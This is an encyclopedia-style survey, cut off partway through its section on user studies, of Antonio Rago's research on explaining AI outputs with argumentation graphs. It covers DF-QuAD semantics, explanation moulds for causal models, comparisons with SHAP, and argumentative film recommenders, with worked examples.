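# Antonio Rago's research on explaining AI through argumentation

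## What Rago's research claims, and the argument graphs it relies on

Antonio Rago is a computer scientist at King's College London who works on explainable AI (XAI), the study of how to explain the outputs of AI models. He specialises in using arguments to explain these outputs. He and his co-authors turn what a model has computed into a graph of reasons for and against its output, then use the graph to build explanations for people. Their tools come from computational argumentation, a branch of AI in which researchers represent conflicting claims formally and work out which ones can be accepted despite the conflicts.

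King's College London's profile *Antonio Rago* lists a master's degree in automotive engineering from Loughborough University, then a doctorate in AI and a postdoctoral post at Imperial College London, before his lectureship at King's. Nearly all of his papers are joint. Francesca Toni of Imperial is by far the most frequent co-author on his *Publications* page, and Pietro Baroni shares much of the theoretical work. Some of Rago's research is not about argumentation. Since 2022 he has worked with Jiang, Leofante and Toni on robust counterfactual explanations, which give advice such as "the bank would have approved the loan had your income been higher" that should stay true after the bank retrains its model. In 2025 he also co-wrote two papers on explaining predictions for Formula One race strategy.

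### The 2024 programme

Rago set out his research programme in *A Little of That Human Touch* (2024), a short paper for the early-career track of IJCAI, one of the main AI conferences. He wrote it alone, so its opinions can be attributed to him specifically, unlike those in his joint papers.

The paper starts from how researchers judge explanations. The main measure that concerns only the model is faithfulness, or how closely an explanation matches what the model computes. Researchers can usually test it on a dataset without asking people. Other measures concern whether people understand and trust the model. Rago calls these more elusive and often subjective, and notes that XAI papers seldom include user studies. He thinks argumentation can do well on both kinds of measure.

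Researchers first extract an argument graph from the model. An "argument" here can be any item that counts for or against another, such as a film's genre, a variable or a group of neurons, and need not be reasoning in words. Researchers use a set of conditions, called an explanation mould, to decide which influences to label as attacks and which as supports. They then generate an explanation from the graph, as a sentence, table, diagram or conversation. Because this second step uses only the graph, the same style of explanation can work for quite different models. Rago suggests that this uniformity could help regulators or give users something familiar.

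Rago claims that explanations of this sort can be faithful, human-like, interactive and contestable. These claims are easiest to understand by comparison with the methods that dominate XAI. SHAP gives each input feature a score for how far it pushed one output above or below the model's average output. A counterfactual explanation names a change to the input that would have changed the output. *Interactive Explanations by Conflict Resolution via Argumentative Exchanges* (Rago, Li and Toni, 2023) calls both kinds "static". Its example is a film recommender that lists the evidence for and against a film. A user may think that one item should count the other way, or that the recommendation is wrong, but the explanation gives her no way to say so.

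Argumentative methods and SHAP both aim for faithfulness, and Rago claims an advantage for argumentative methods only "in certain conditions". The contrast is sharper on interactivity, since a user can add an attack to a graph of attacks and supports, and the system can answer with a further support. Contestability goes further, because the user's challenge should be able to change the decision. Rago points out that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people a right to contest certain automated decisions. In the IJCAI paper he writes only that argumentation "seems a natural fit" for contestability. He and twelve co-authors, including Leofante and Toni, make a stronger claim in the title of a paper from the same year, *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation*, listed on his *Publications* page. The claim that argumentative explanations are human-like underlies the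 others, because it is the reason for expecting people to find such graphs easier to follow than a list of scores.

### From attack graphs to DF-QuAD

The formal starting point is a 1995 paper by Phan Minh Dung. A Dung framework is a pair: a set of arguments and a relation of attack between them. The content of the arguments drops out, and only the pattern of attacks matters. Petrović, Teovanović and colleagues (2024), in *Human Compliance with Normative Principles in Argumentation*, use an example with three arguments:

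- A: It's not going to rain today.
- B: But look at all these clouds, it will rain.
- C: Those clouds are cumulus, so they do not produce rain.

Suppose argument B attacks argument A, and argument C attacks B. Nothing attacks C, so C is accepted and B is rejected. A is then accepted because C defends it against B. Researchers call this reinstatement. In general, a set of arguments is admissible if no member attacks another and the set attacks every argument that attacks a member. The largest admissible set in this example contains A and C.

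Such a graph is too limited for Rago's purposes because it can represent reasons in favour of an argument only as attacks on its attackers, and because each argument is either in an accepted set or out of it. A bipolar argumentation framework (BAF) addresses the first limitation by adding a relation of support alongside attack. A quantitative bipolar argumentation framework (QBAF) also gives each argument a base score, which is its strength before its attackers and supporters are considered. The base score can reflect information from outside the graph, such as votes on social media or the sentiment of film reviews. A gradual semantics is a rule for computing each argument's final strength from its base score and the final strengths of its attackers and supporters.

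Many such rules exist. The one that recurs in the group's work is DF-QuAD, which Rago, Toni, Marco Aurisicchio and Baroni published in 2016. Its strengths lie between 0 and 1, and it works in two stages, as Rago and colleagues set out. The first stage pools the attackers into one number and the supporters into another. A single strength stays as it is. Two strengths v1 and v2 combine into

v1 + v2 − v1·v2

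and any further ones join one at a time by the same formula. With no attackers, or no supporters, the pooled number is 0. The second stage adjusts the base score v0 by the difference between the pooled attack v− and the pooled support v+:

- if v− is at least v+, the final strength is v0 − v0·(v− − v+);
- if v+ is larger, the final strength is v0 + (1 − v0)·(v+ − v−).

Attack removes a fraction of an argument's strength, and support closes a fraction of the gap between that strength and 1. Equal attack and support cancel out, leaving the base score unchanged.

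The following example comes from the same paper, with content invented here to make it easier to follow. Argument e, "this film is worth watching", has a base score of 0.7. Argument a, "the acting is poor" (0.8), attacks e, and b, "the script is good" (0.4), supports it. Argument c, "the lead was miscast" (0.6), supports a. The calculation starts with the outermost arguments and works inwards. Nothing attacks or supports b or c, so they keep their base scores. Argument a has one supporter and no attackers, so its strength is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.92. For e, the attack of 0.92 exceeds the support of 0.4 by 0.52, so its final strength is 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.52 = 0.336. If 0.5 is the neutral point, the verdict changes from favourable to unfavourable. Without c, the final strength of e would be 0.42, so c accounts for part of the fall despite having no direct link to e.

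With this formula, once one attacker has a strength of 1, further attackers change nothing, because the pooled attack is already at its maximum. Some rival semantics avoid this. The formula's dependence on the base scores is more important. If a had started at 0.2 instead of 0.8, with the graph otherwise unchanged, e would have ended at 0.504, which would have reversed the verdict. *Have You Been Convinced?* (2026), which applies gradual semantics to online discussions, calls the setting of these initial strengths "critical yet underexplored". The numbers can come from the model or its data when the graph represents a model, but somebody has to measure or guess them when it is supposed to represent a person's reasoning.

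### Do people weigh arguments this way?

Rago gives two grounds for calling argumentation human-like. The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber theorise that human reasoning is wholly argumentative, and Charles Antaki and Ivan Leudar held that most statements people make when explaining things are argumentative too. Neither claim implies that people combine reasons by anything like the formulas above. Someone could accept Mercier and Sperber's theory entirely and still think that DF-QuAD describes human judgement poorly. Rago himself writes that the "professed advantages" in matching human behaviour still need user studies to validate them.

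Other researchers ran most of the relevant experiments. For the support relation, Rago relies on Polberg and Hunter's *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation* (2017). They showed online participants two invented dialogues about flu vaccines, each with five steps, and kept 40 responses per dialogue from 69 people who had passed language, attention and comprehension checks. At every step, participants said how far they agreed with each statement and whether it was a reason for or against earlier ones. They reported positive links that attacks on attackers could not explain. This is good evidence that people see support as more than defence, so Rago's reading of the study is fair on that point.

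A BAF assumes that each link is plainly an attack or a support, but in the same data, ordinary readers of ordinary text often disagreed about which. In the first dialogue, one speaker says that hospital staff do not need flu shots, and the other replies that staff are exposed to the virus a lot and would do well to get them. At the opening step, 18 participants drew this reply as an attack and 18 drew it as a support. At every step, at most half of the participants marked all the attacks that Polberg and Hunter had intended, and at the last step only 30% did. Most participants could tell which statements were connected but had trouble identifying the kind of connection. Polberg and Hunter suspect that the task itself confused people, and they call their results only indicative.

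In *Graphical Representation Enhances Human Compliance with Principles for Graded Argumentation Semantics*, Vesic, Yun and Teovanovic (2022) studied how people judge the strength of arguments. Their 98 participants were master's students in Belgrade with no background in argumentation theory. After a short tutorial, the students rated arguments from 1 (very weak) to 4 (very strong) in 16 tasks. Forty-one students saw only the text, and the other 57 also saw the attack graph. The table gives the average share of answers that fitted each principle. Its last column, derived from the DF-QuAD formulas, applies to graphs that contain attacks but no loops.

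| Principle | Text only | Text and graph | Does DF-QuAD obey it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independence: unconnected arguments do not affect each other's ranking | 73.1% | 88.8% | Yes |
| Anonymity within a task: arguments in matching positions are equally strong | 71.5% | 91.4% | Only if their base scores match |
| Anonymity between tasks: graphs of the same shape get the same ranking, whatever the content | 24.9% | 63.5% | Only if the base scores match |
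| Void precedence: an argument with no attackers beats any argument that has some | 47.3% | 73.0% | Only with equal base scores, strictly between 0 and 1 |
| Maximality: an argument with no attackers has full strength | 38.8% | 57.2% | Only if its base score is 1 |

The graph helped on all five. People complied least with the principles that require them to ignore their own opinion of an argument's content, which counts against pure attack graphs much more than against QBAFs. Someone who finds an argument implausible will not call it "very strong" merely because nobody has attacked it, and a QBAF can represent that judgement with a base score below 1. Vesic and colleagues propose trying initial weights next.

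If researchers may choose the base scores after seeing the ratings, a QBAF can fit many patterns of judgement, so fitting them proves little. The rain example shows the problem. Petrović and colleagues gave 1,048 people in Britain and the United States either that example or a similar one about natural and lab-produced water, with or without the graph. They counted an answer as reinstatement if it rated C at least as strong as A, and A stronger than B. Between 10.3% and 16.5% of each group answered that way, while 44.4% to 69.8% gave answers that fit void precedence. This time the graph made no significant difference to either result. The group that read the rain example without a graph rated A, the defended argument, lowest, with an average of 2.30 out of 5, compared with 3.16 for B and 4.14 for C.

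If all three arguments have a base score of 0.5, DF-QuAD produces a different order from the one people chose, with C at 0.5, A at 0.375 and B at 0.25. If A's base score is low enough, the formula reproduces people's order. There is some reason to give A a lower score, since it is a bare assertion and B at least mentions some clouds, and Petrović and colleagues suggest much the same explanation. They also suggest that people lowered their rating of B when C attacked it but didn't raise their rating of A in response. Their experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, because nobody rated A before seeing the other arguments. Each person also saw only one scenario, and a programming error left the groups very unequal in size.

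Rahwan and colleagues had used the better design in 2010, introducing the arguments one at a time and asking about A at each stage. People's judgements broadly followed reinstatement, but A ended up less acceptable than it was alone. A gradual semantics gives the same ordering. With base scores of 0.5, DF-QuAD scores A at 0.5 alone, 0.25 once B attacks it, and 0.375 once C attacks B. This is probably the result that best supports the group's approach, although it covers only one small pattern of attacks, with no supporting arguments.

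More recent work has not strengthened the case for reinstatement. Teovanović, Vesic and Yun (2026), in *Human compliance with computational argumentation principles*, report a second study that partly replicated the 2022 results. Graphs again helped with the older principles but not with newly added ones, including reinstatement, while a brief tutorial improved performance on several. They conclude that participants' intuition about defence "diverges significantly from that of the researchers". This matters for explanations that involve chains of attacks. In the film example, a user rebutting "the acting is poor" would be relying on defence, and so would a system that answered her objection by attacking it.

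The group has run one test of its own with full QBAFs. For *Predicting Human Judgement in Online Debates with Argumentation* (2024), Oluokun, Paulino-Passos and colleagues collected 823 threads from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. A language model labelled each comment as attacking or supporting the post or comment above it, and a gradual semantics then scored the claim that the poster was not at fault. On 165 threads reserved for testing, eight combinations of semantics and base scores reached F1 scores (a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms) of 0.74 to 0.83. DF-QuAD scored about 0.82 whether the base scores were all equal or rose with a comment's upvotes. A rule that always cleared the poster would have scored about 0.65, so the graph does help predict the judgements.

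Oluokun and colleagues "tentatively" suggest that their method could be a plausible model of human reasoning during such debates. Their result doesn't show that much, because the official verdict was the one given in the most upvoted top-level comment, so the system was predicting a crowd's conclusion from the crowd's own comments. It could do this without weighing the thread the way any single reader does. The base scores also had to be tuned on the other 658 threads. In one thread where every comment supported the one above it, DF-QuAD could not raise the claim above the neutral point with a base score of 0.1.

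In *Learnable Multi-Attribute Gradual Semantics for Predicting Persuasion in Argumentative Debates*, Pireaud, David and colleagues (2026) take these difficulties as a reason to stop fixing the formula in advance. They write that existing gradual semantics are "weakly grounded in empirical data". Using 600 debates in which participants had rated their agreement with the topic before and after, they trained the weights of a gradual semantics to predict who would change their mind. The trained version beat neural networks and language models on most measures. Their evidence is closer to individual judgement than a Reddit verdict is, but it depends on graphs drawn by a language model. The best of the four models they tried scored only 44.3 out of 100 for agreement with human experts on which statements attack or support which.

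## Turning a model's workings into an argument graph

The graphs in those experiments came from conversations, where people had already said what they were arguing about. A classifier only takes in numbers and puts out a probability, so somebody must decide which of its parts to treat as arguments and which connections to label as attacks or supports. In *Explaining Causal Models with Argumentation*, Rago, Baroni and Toni (2022) propose a general way to make these decisions. They define it for causal models, and the group later applied it to classifiers.

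### The pizzeria example

A causal model consists of variables and equations. Exogenous variables, written U, get their values from outside the model. Endogenous variables, written V, get theirs from other variables through the equations. Rago and colleagues use a model of some friends deciding whether to enter a pizzeria, in which every variable is either 1 (true) or 0 (false):

- U1: the menu has the right spelling of "margherita", the pizza, instead of "margarita", the cocktail.
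- U2: the pizzas come with pineapple.
- V1: the place seems genuinely Italian.
- V2: the friends go in.

The equation V1 = U1 and not U2 means that the place seems Italian exactly when the spelling is right and there is no pineapple. The equation V2 = V1 means that the friends go in exactly when the place seems Italian.

The first step is to draw the influence graph, which has an arrow from each variable to every variable whose equation uses it. Here the arrows run from U1 and U2 to V1, and from V1 to V2. They show which variables affect which others, but not whether pineapple helps or hurts.

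That information comes from the explanation mould, a set of yes-or-no tests, one for each kind of relation the explanation will contain. For a given input, arrows that pass the attack test become attacks, those that pass the support test become supports, and the rest are removed. The result is a BAF whose arguments are the model's variables. It explains the model's behaviour for that input only, and another input may produce a different graph.

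To write the tests, Rago and colleagues run a familiar idea backwards. Researchers usually start with a graph and ask whether a gradual semantics behaves sensibly on it. One property they look for is bi-variate reinforcement: strengthening an attacker can never strengthen its target, and strengthening a supporter can never weaken its target. DF-QuAD has this property. In a causal model the strengths are already there, in the form of the variables' values, and the labels are missing. Rago and colleagues therefore treat the values as if some gradual semantics had produced them, and give an arrow whichever label would make that semantics obey the property. An arrow from W1 to W2 is an attack, for a given input, if it meets three conditions:

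1. Raising W1 above its current value, by any amount, never raises W2.
2. Lowering W1 below its current value, by any amount, never lowers W2.
3. At least one of these changes does move W2, downwards when W1 rises or upwards when W1 falls.

For a support, W2 has to move in the same direction as W1 instead. The third condition excludes arrows that have no effect, which would otherwise count as both attacks and supports. Rago and colleagues call the result a reinforcement explanation. Applying the tests to all four possible inputs gives these labels:

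| U1 (spelling) | U2 (pineapple) | V1 and V2 | U1 to V1 | U2 to V1 | V1 to V2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | support | attack | support |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | none | attack | support |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | support | none | support |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | none | none | support |

In the first row, the friends go in. Pineapple is absent and has a strength of 0, but it still appears as an attacker because adding some would make the place stop seeming Italian.

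In the last row, the menu has a misspelling and there is pineapple on the pizzas, but the graph contains no reason for V1 being 0. An onlooker would say that the friends had two good reasons to stay away. Neither arrow meets the third condition, however, because correcting only the spelling or removing only the pineapple would change nothing. Rago and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations "are not meant to cover cases where multiple variable changes are needed". This could matter a good deal in practice, because a loan applicant who fails on two separate grounds would get an emptier explanation than one who fails on a single ground.

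The first two conditions leave a second kind of gap, in which a variable affects the outcome but its arrow gets no label. Suppose a pizza gets worse if the oven becomes either hotter or cooler than it is now. The arrow from temperature to quality cannot be a support, because raising the temperature lowers the quality, or an attack, because lowering the temperature does too. A cook might still name the oven temperature first when explaining why the pizza is good. The tests also require ordered values, so they do not apply directly to a variable such as a person's home town.

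People also choose the mould, and a different mould gives a different graph. *Forging Argumentative Explanations from Causal Models* (Rago, Russo and colleagues, 2021), an earlier workshop paper, illustrates this with a mould that has only a support test. For the first row of the table, that mould keeps the spelling and leaves out the pineapple. The paper treats the freedom to choose a mould as a benefit, since different users may accept different kinds of reason. This freedom also means that two accurate graphs of the same decision can give people different impressions of it.

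### What the proofs guarantee

Rago and colleagues prove several properties of reinforcement explanations, three of which relate to faithfulness. Uniqueness means that once people have chosen which variables to include, each input has exactly one graph. Users therefore don't get two different explanations of the same decision, as they can with methods that rely on random sampling. Uniqueness has little to do with accuracy, since a method that labelled every arrow an attack would also give each input exactly one graph.

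Relevance means that every attack or support is an arrow in the influence graph. Pineapple affects the decision to stay outside only through whether the place seems Italian, so it can never appear as a direct reason for that decision.

The strongest property is counterfactuality, which holds for models whose variables are all 0 or 1. If one variable attacks or supports another, flipping the first always flips the second, so anyone with access to the model can test each link. The guarantee is weaker for graded variables. At least one change to the first variable affects the second, and no change affects it in the wrong direction. The attack or support label doesn't show how large a change is needed or how large its effect would be.

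These guarantees also cover one link at a time, and links do not always combine as a reader would expect. Suppose that B and D each copy A, and that C is 1 only when B and D differ. If A is 1, the graph correctly shows A supporting B and D, and both of them attacking C. Switching A off also switches off B and D, so C stays at 0, although a reader would naturally conclude from the graph that C should rise.

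Finally, the proofs apply only to the causal model. If that model is a simplified description of another system, the proofs don't guarantee that it describes that system accurately.

### Classifiers, and a comparison with SHAP

*Explaining classifiers' outputs with causal models and argumentation* (Rago, Russo and colleagues, 2023) reports the first experiments with the method. Each classifier was turned into a very simple causal model, with the input features as exogenous variables and an arrow from every feature to the output. This treats the classifier as a black box. It also makes the relevance property mostly trivial, since the influence graph already contains every link that an explanation could include.

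The researchers used two public datasets. The FICO dataset has 10,458 credit records with 23 features, all naturally ordered. The COMPAS dataset, on criminal defendants and reoffending, has 6,950 records with 12 features, six of which have a natural order. They gave the other six a random order so that the tests would work. On each dataset they trained a naive Bayes classifier, which combines a separate probability for each feature, and a neural network with one hidden layer of 32 neurons. They then compared the attacks and supports with the negative and positive scores from SHAP.

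| Dataset and classifier | Accuracy | Arrows with a label | Agreement with SHAP | Which method reversed more decisions? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FICO, neural network | 71.7% | 87.3% | 39.8% | Argument graph, in every setting |
| FICO, naive Bayes | 71.9% | 28.3% | 30.2% | Mixed |
| COMPAS, neural network | 70.5% | 77.3% | 16.0% | SHAP, in most settings |
| COMPAS, naive Bayes | 71.6% | 64.2% | 7.2% | SHAP, in most settings |

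Much of the low agreement comes from a difference in meaning. If a borrower has never missed a payment, SHAP would normally give that zero a positive score, because it favours approval. In the argument graph, missed payments attack approval, because more of them would make approval less likely. Both statements are true, even though their signs are opposite. Rago, Russo and colleagues make the same point in general terms and warn that conveying the right meaning to users is "crucial and nontrivial".

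The share of arrows with a label is more worrying. For naive Bayes on the FICO data, the explanations left out more than 70% of the links between features and output. This is probably because naive Bayes learns a separate probability for each band of a feature's values, so its output can rise from one band to the next and then fall again, and a link like that gets no label. A reader of the graph would have no way to know that the classifier is using those features.

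The last column of the table shows the results of a practical test, in which the researchers changed each method's one to five most important features and counted how often the classifier's decision reversed. To rank features for the argument graph, they took every value in the promising direction that would reverse the decision by itself, divided the resulting change in probability by the number of steps from the current value, and added up the results. This favours their method, because the ranking already uses the outcome that the test measures, while SHAP's scores serve a different purpose, so the win on FICO's neural network is modest evidence. The losses on COMPAS are more informative, and Rago, Russo and colleagues attribute them to the random orderings. The ranking also gives an importance of zero to any feature without a label, even if one of its values would have reversed the decision.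 The researchers describe the whole evaluation as preliminary.

### Descriptive accuracy

In *Achieving descriptive accuracy in explanations via argumentation*, published the same year, Albini, Rago and colleagues (2023) tried to define a faithful explanation so that they could prove which methods provide one. An explanation has descriptive accuracy if its contents correspond to how the system works. They start with the example of a patient who is told that a medical system predicts a high risk of disease, partly because of a high value in a blood test. The patient changes his habits to lower the value. If the system would have made the same prediction with a low value, the explanation has misled him, even if the prediction was accurate.

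Albini and colleagues define three versions of descriptive accuracy for probabilistic classifiers. The naive version requires each feature in the explanation to have a basis in the model. The structural version requires the explanation to follow the classifier's known internal structure. The dialectical version requires attacks to match real negative influences and supports to match real positive ones.

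One of their examples is a small classifier that predicts a drop in consumer confidence from three facts: whether the currency has lost value, whether the housing market is healthy and whether the news is bad. When all three are true, it gives the drop a probability of 0.60. The probability would be the same if the currency had held its value, so the devaluation makes no difference here. If all eight combinations of facts are equally likely, SHAP still gives the devaluation a score of about +0.04, because it averages over other situations, and the devaluation matters in some of them.

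Albini and colleagues proved that neither SHAP nor LIME, another popular method for scoring features, is guaranteed to meet any of the three requirements. Their method, DARX, meets all of them by construction. When they tested real classifiers, SHAP, LIME and variants of the two often violated the requirements. In a user study, the dialectical requirement mostly matched people's judgement.

This is a real improvement on asking people whether an explanation seems right, but the standard and the method that meets it come from the same ideas. The last row of the pizzeria table shows the drawback of a rule that admits a feature only when changing it alone would matter, because the rule excludes both the misspelling and the pineapple. SHAP does better there. With all four inputs equally likely, it gives each feature a score of −0.125, which divides the blame sensibly. SHAP can credit a feature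 that makes no difference to the case at hand, while the argumentative methods can omit two features that would each have been enough. Which mistake is worse depends on whether the user wants to know what to change or why the decision went as it did.

### Inside neural networks

The explanations of classifiers in the SHAP comparison all use only a model's inputs and outputs. Rago distinguishes these from mechanistic explanations, which draw on the model's internal workings. Nico Potyka showed in 2021 that the computation of a simple feed-forward network corresponds exactly to a QBAF under a particular gradual semantics. This argument graph is perfectly faithful to the network but, unless the network is very small, far too large to read.

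*Deep Argumentative Explanations* (2020) and Argflow, a software toolkit that Dejl and colleagues presented in 2021, deal with the problem by selecting neurons, or groups of them, to serve as arguments. Rago gives the example of a network that classifies texts by topic, in which a filter that responds roughly to military terms attacks the classification "Business". A user who selects the filter sees which words in the text activated it. The attack comes from the network's computation, but "military terms" is a person's summary of what the filter responds to, and it could be wrong even when the attack is correct.

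SpArX, by Ayoobi, Potyka and Toni (2023), makes the network sparser before translating it into a graph. In his 2024 overview, Rago reports that SpArX beat its baselines on faithfulness, the only such result he gives there for neural networks. *Free Argumentative Exchanges for Explaining Image Classifiers* (Kori, Rago and Toni, 2025) replaces the single graph with a debate between two agents that argue for different classes. Such a debate can't be read directly off the classifier's connections, so its faithfulness has to be measured rather than proved.

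None of this covers transformers, the architecture behind large language models. In 2024 Rago wrote that, as far as he knew, they had no argumentative representation. He does not seem to have published one since, as no title in his list of publications, which runs to early 2026, mentions one. He and his colleagues have instead taken what he called the simpler route and built argumentation around language models. The definition of a mould does not rule out transformers, since their computation for a single input contains no loops. But the tests require trying many values of each variable, and Rago, Baroni and Toni left the question of how much computation this takes to future work. A graph of a transformer would also need arguments that mean something to people, which is already hard to achieve with a few filters.

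### Should anyone explain a black box?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, objects to explaining black boxes at all. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues that an explanation cannot match a black box everywhere, because if it did, nobody would need the original model. Wherever the two differ, she says, the explanation is false. She adds that when the data have meaningful features, a model that people can read directly is often just as accurate, so there is no good reason to use a black box for decisions about bail or credit.

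The group's own results fit her second point. Naive Bayes was slightly more accurate than the neural network on both FICO and COMPAS. This doesn't settle the matter, because Rago, Russo and colleagues weren't trying to get the best performance from either model, but their experiment gives no evidence that the less readable model is needed.

Rudin's first point is mainly about explanations that imitate a black box with a second, simpler model, so it has less force against explanation moulds. A reinforcement explanation makes no predictions of its own. Its labels show how the original model responds to changes, so a correctly computed graph is incomplete but not false. The objection applies more directly to SpArX, which replaces the original network with a smaller one. People can still draw false conclusions from a graph whose links are all true, as the pizzeria and the case of A, B, C and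 D show.

Albini and colleagues give the best reply in a footnote, where they say that interpretable models may need explaining too. A Bayesian network can be too large to take in, and many people cannot follow probabilities. Giving this reply means largely accepting Rudin's advice about which model to use for a loan, while keeping argumentation as a way to present that model to the applicant. The group did something similar with recommender systems, designing the model and its argument graph together.

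## Explaining recommendations and testing the explanations on users

*Argumentation-Based Recommendations* (Rago, Cocarascu and Toni, 2018) presents a film recommender whose calculations follow the links of an argument graph. Because the recommender computes with the graph itself, there is no need to show separately that the graph represents the model accurately.

### Films and actors as arguments

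The arguments are films and their aspects, which are actors, genres or directors. Users can rate both films and aspects, and ratings run from −1 (one star) to 1 (five stars), with three stars as 0. The system predicts any rating a user hasn't given. It predicts her rating of an actor from the ratings that she and similar users gave the actor's films. It predicts her rating of a film from the ratings of the film's aspects and similar users' ratings of the film. These numbers are the strengths of the arguments.

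An actor with a positive rating supports the films he appears in, and one with a negative rating attacks them. Films support or attack their aspects in the same way. The 2018 system also has a third relation, neutralising, for ratings of 0. If a user loves one actor in a film and the system has no information about the other nine, those nine weaken her favourite's effect because the system averages over the cast.

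Rago and colleagues tested the system on 528 films with about 260,000 Netflix ratings from 37,000 users. They counted a prediction as correct if it came within one star of the user's rating. Their system was correct 93.3% to 94.9% of the time, depending on the set-up, compared with 83.4% to 88.2% for six standard methods. The measure is lenient, because a system that predicted four stars for everything would be correct for every film that a user had rated three, four or five.

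The 2018 method lost its lead when Rago, Cocarascu and colleagues (2020) retested it in *Argumentation as a Framework for Interactive Explanations for Recommendations*. They used the same Netflix films but split the data differently and changed how they found similar users. The 2018 method scored 77%, below all six standard methods, which scored 84% to 88%. A revised version scored 86%. On two datasets from MovieLens, a film-rating site, the revised version ranked in the middle on one and last on the other. Rago and colleagues attributed the change in the 2018 method's results to the larger number of ratings in the new test. *When factorization meets argumentation* (2024), by other researchers, reports that another recommender that uses argumentation outperformed both versions. The 2018 figures are now mainly of historical interest, and overall the revised system was about as accurate as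 the standard methods of its time.

### Correcting a recommendation

The 2020 paper illustrates the revised system with *Breakfast at Tiffany's*. A user has rated *My Fair Lady* 1, *The Birds* 0.4 and *The Umbrellas of Cherbourg* −0.8. All three count as dramas, so drama gets their average, 0.2. Audrey Hepburn gets 1 from *My Fair Lady*, and romance gets −0.8 from *The Umbrellas of Cherbourg*. For this user, actors have a weight of 0.5 and genres 0.8.

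The system first averages within each type. Actors contribute 1, since Hepburn is the only one in the example, and genres contribute (0.2 − 0.8)/2 = −0.3. It then takes the weighted average of the types:

(0.5 × 1 + 0.8 × (−0.3)) / (0.5 + 0.8) = 0.26 / 1.3 = 0.2

Hepburn and drama support the film, romance attacks it, and the system mildly recommends it. Now suppose the user objects that she enjoyed *My Fair Lady* in spite of Hepburn, and sets Hepburn's rating to −0.5:

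(0.5 × (−0.5) + 0.8 × (−0.3)) / 1.3 = −0.49 / 1.3 ≈ −0.38

Hepburn's support has turned into an attack, and the system no longer recommends the film. It also lowers its predictions for all the other Hepburn films that the user hasn't rated.

This follows from a property that Rago and colleagues call fluid monotonicity. If one argument attacks or supports another, changing the first argument's strength moves the second's in the same direction. An attacker here is an argument with a negative rating, so raising the rating makes the attack milder and, past zero, turns it into support. In DF-QuAD, by contrast, a stronger attacker weakens its target.

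The property holds for corrections to aspects because a film's predicted rating is an average in which every weight is above zero, and such an average rises whenever one of its members rises and the rest stay the same. The 2018 system allowed weights of zero, so a correction could leave a film's predicted rating unchanged, and Rago and colleagues accept that they cannot guarantee the property there. Recommenders in general are further from guaranteeing it. Many describe each film by a list of numerical factors inferred from ratings, with no entry for Hepburn that a user could correct. Even in a model with such an entry, the predicted rating might fall whether the user raised or lowered that entry, just as the pizza in the earlier example gets worse whether the oven is turned up or down.

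Corrections to films are less reliable, because they can move a director's predicted rating the wrong way. Suppose a user has given one star (−1) to one of a director's two films, and similar users' ratings of the other, which she hasn't rated, average 0.5. In two of their three accuracy tests, Rago and colleagues gave similar users' ratings a weight of 0.1. With that weight, the director's predicted rating is (−1 + 0.1 × 0.5)/1.1, or about −0.86. The user now says that she disliked the other film too and gives it two stars (−0.5). Since she has rated both films herself, the system drops the similar users' ratings and averages −1 and −0.5, which gives −0.75. The director's predicted rating has risen even though she replaced a positive rating of his film with a negative one. The published proof sketch does not cover this case, in which the user rates a film that previously had only similar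 users' ratings.

Even where the guarantee holds, it covers only the direction in which a prediction changes, not whether the new prediction is better. If a user disliked one Hepburn film for its plot but blamed Hepburn, the system would make worse predictions for other Hepburn films the user would have enjoyed. The group has sometimes claimed more than this. In the abstract of the 2020 paper, they promise a guarantee that recommendations "will improve with time", although they only "posit" this in the body. On Imperial College London's *Recommender System* page, the group advertises future recommendations "guaranteed to be more suited to each user's individual preferences". The page cites only the 2018 paper, in which the group warns that feedback may sometimes harm accurate recommendations.

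### Tables, sentences and conversations

An argument graph of a few thousand films is no use to someone choosing what to watch, so the system has to select from it. Rago and colleagues designed three formats, each of which lets the user correct what she sees:

- A table lists up to three aspects with their types and star ratings. For *Breakfast at Tiffany's* it has Hepburn at five stars and drama at three. The user can change the ratings.
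- A short text follows a single chain of reasons: the system thinks the user will like the film because of its actors, because it has inferred that she likes Hepburn, because she liked *My Fair Lady*. Set replies let her reject a link, for instance by answering that she dislikes Hepburn or doesn't care about actors.
- A conversation goes through the same chain one step at a time. At each step the user can either ask why or make a correction.

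Each correction a user can make changes a particular number. If she says that she doesn't care about actors, the system lowers the weight on actors. In the original example, changing that weight from 0.5 to 0.25 lowers the prediction for the film from 0.2 to about 0.01. The same change would raise the prediction for a film whose actors she dislikes, which is presumably what she wants.

All three formats give only supporters when the system recommends a film and only attackers when it advises against one. A user who is told about Hepburn never learns that romance counted against *Breakfast at Tiffany's*. This keeps the explanations short, but users don't see the reasons on both sides, which were the main attraction of a bipolar graph.

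The group has also applied the approach to reviews. Rotten Tomatoes scores a film by the percentage of critics who reviewed it positively, so a film that every critic mildly likes gets 100%. Cocarascu, Rago and Toni (2019), in *Extracting dialogical explanations for review aggregations with argumentative dialogical agents*, proposed an alternative that uses a QBAF. Language-processing software finds what the reviews say about a film and its parts, such as the acting, and turns the sentiment about each part into a base score. Rago explains that a well-reviewed part supports a well-reviewed film and a poorly reviewed part attacks it. These relations reverse when the film has poor reviews, so bad acting supports the case that the film is bad. A gradual semantics computes the film's overall strength, and a dialogue lets users ask why the film received that result.

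Cocarascu and colleagues found that these strengths were comparable with the Rotten Tomatoes scores, a slightly odd target since they describe the Rotten Tomatoes method as arguably over-simplified. The explanations are faithful to the aggregation, as Rago says, but not necessarily to the critics, whose meaning the software may have misread. Rago, Cocarascu, Oksanen and Toni published a longer journal version in 2025. Gao, Muyassar and colleagues (2025), in *ADA-X*, presented an automated version and compared its output with the original ratings on Amazon and Disneyland reviews. They used a language model to judge how well the system had worked out which parts belong to which wholes.

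### What users made of the explanations

Rago and colleagues tested their three formats on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They showed each of 75 participants 70 films to rate. Those who rated enough of them then saw films that the system expected them to like or dislike. Only the 51 people who disagreed with a prediction went on to the explanations. Of these, 32 saw the table and the text, and 19 saw the text and the conversation.

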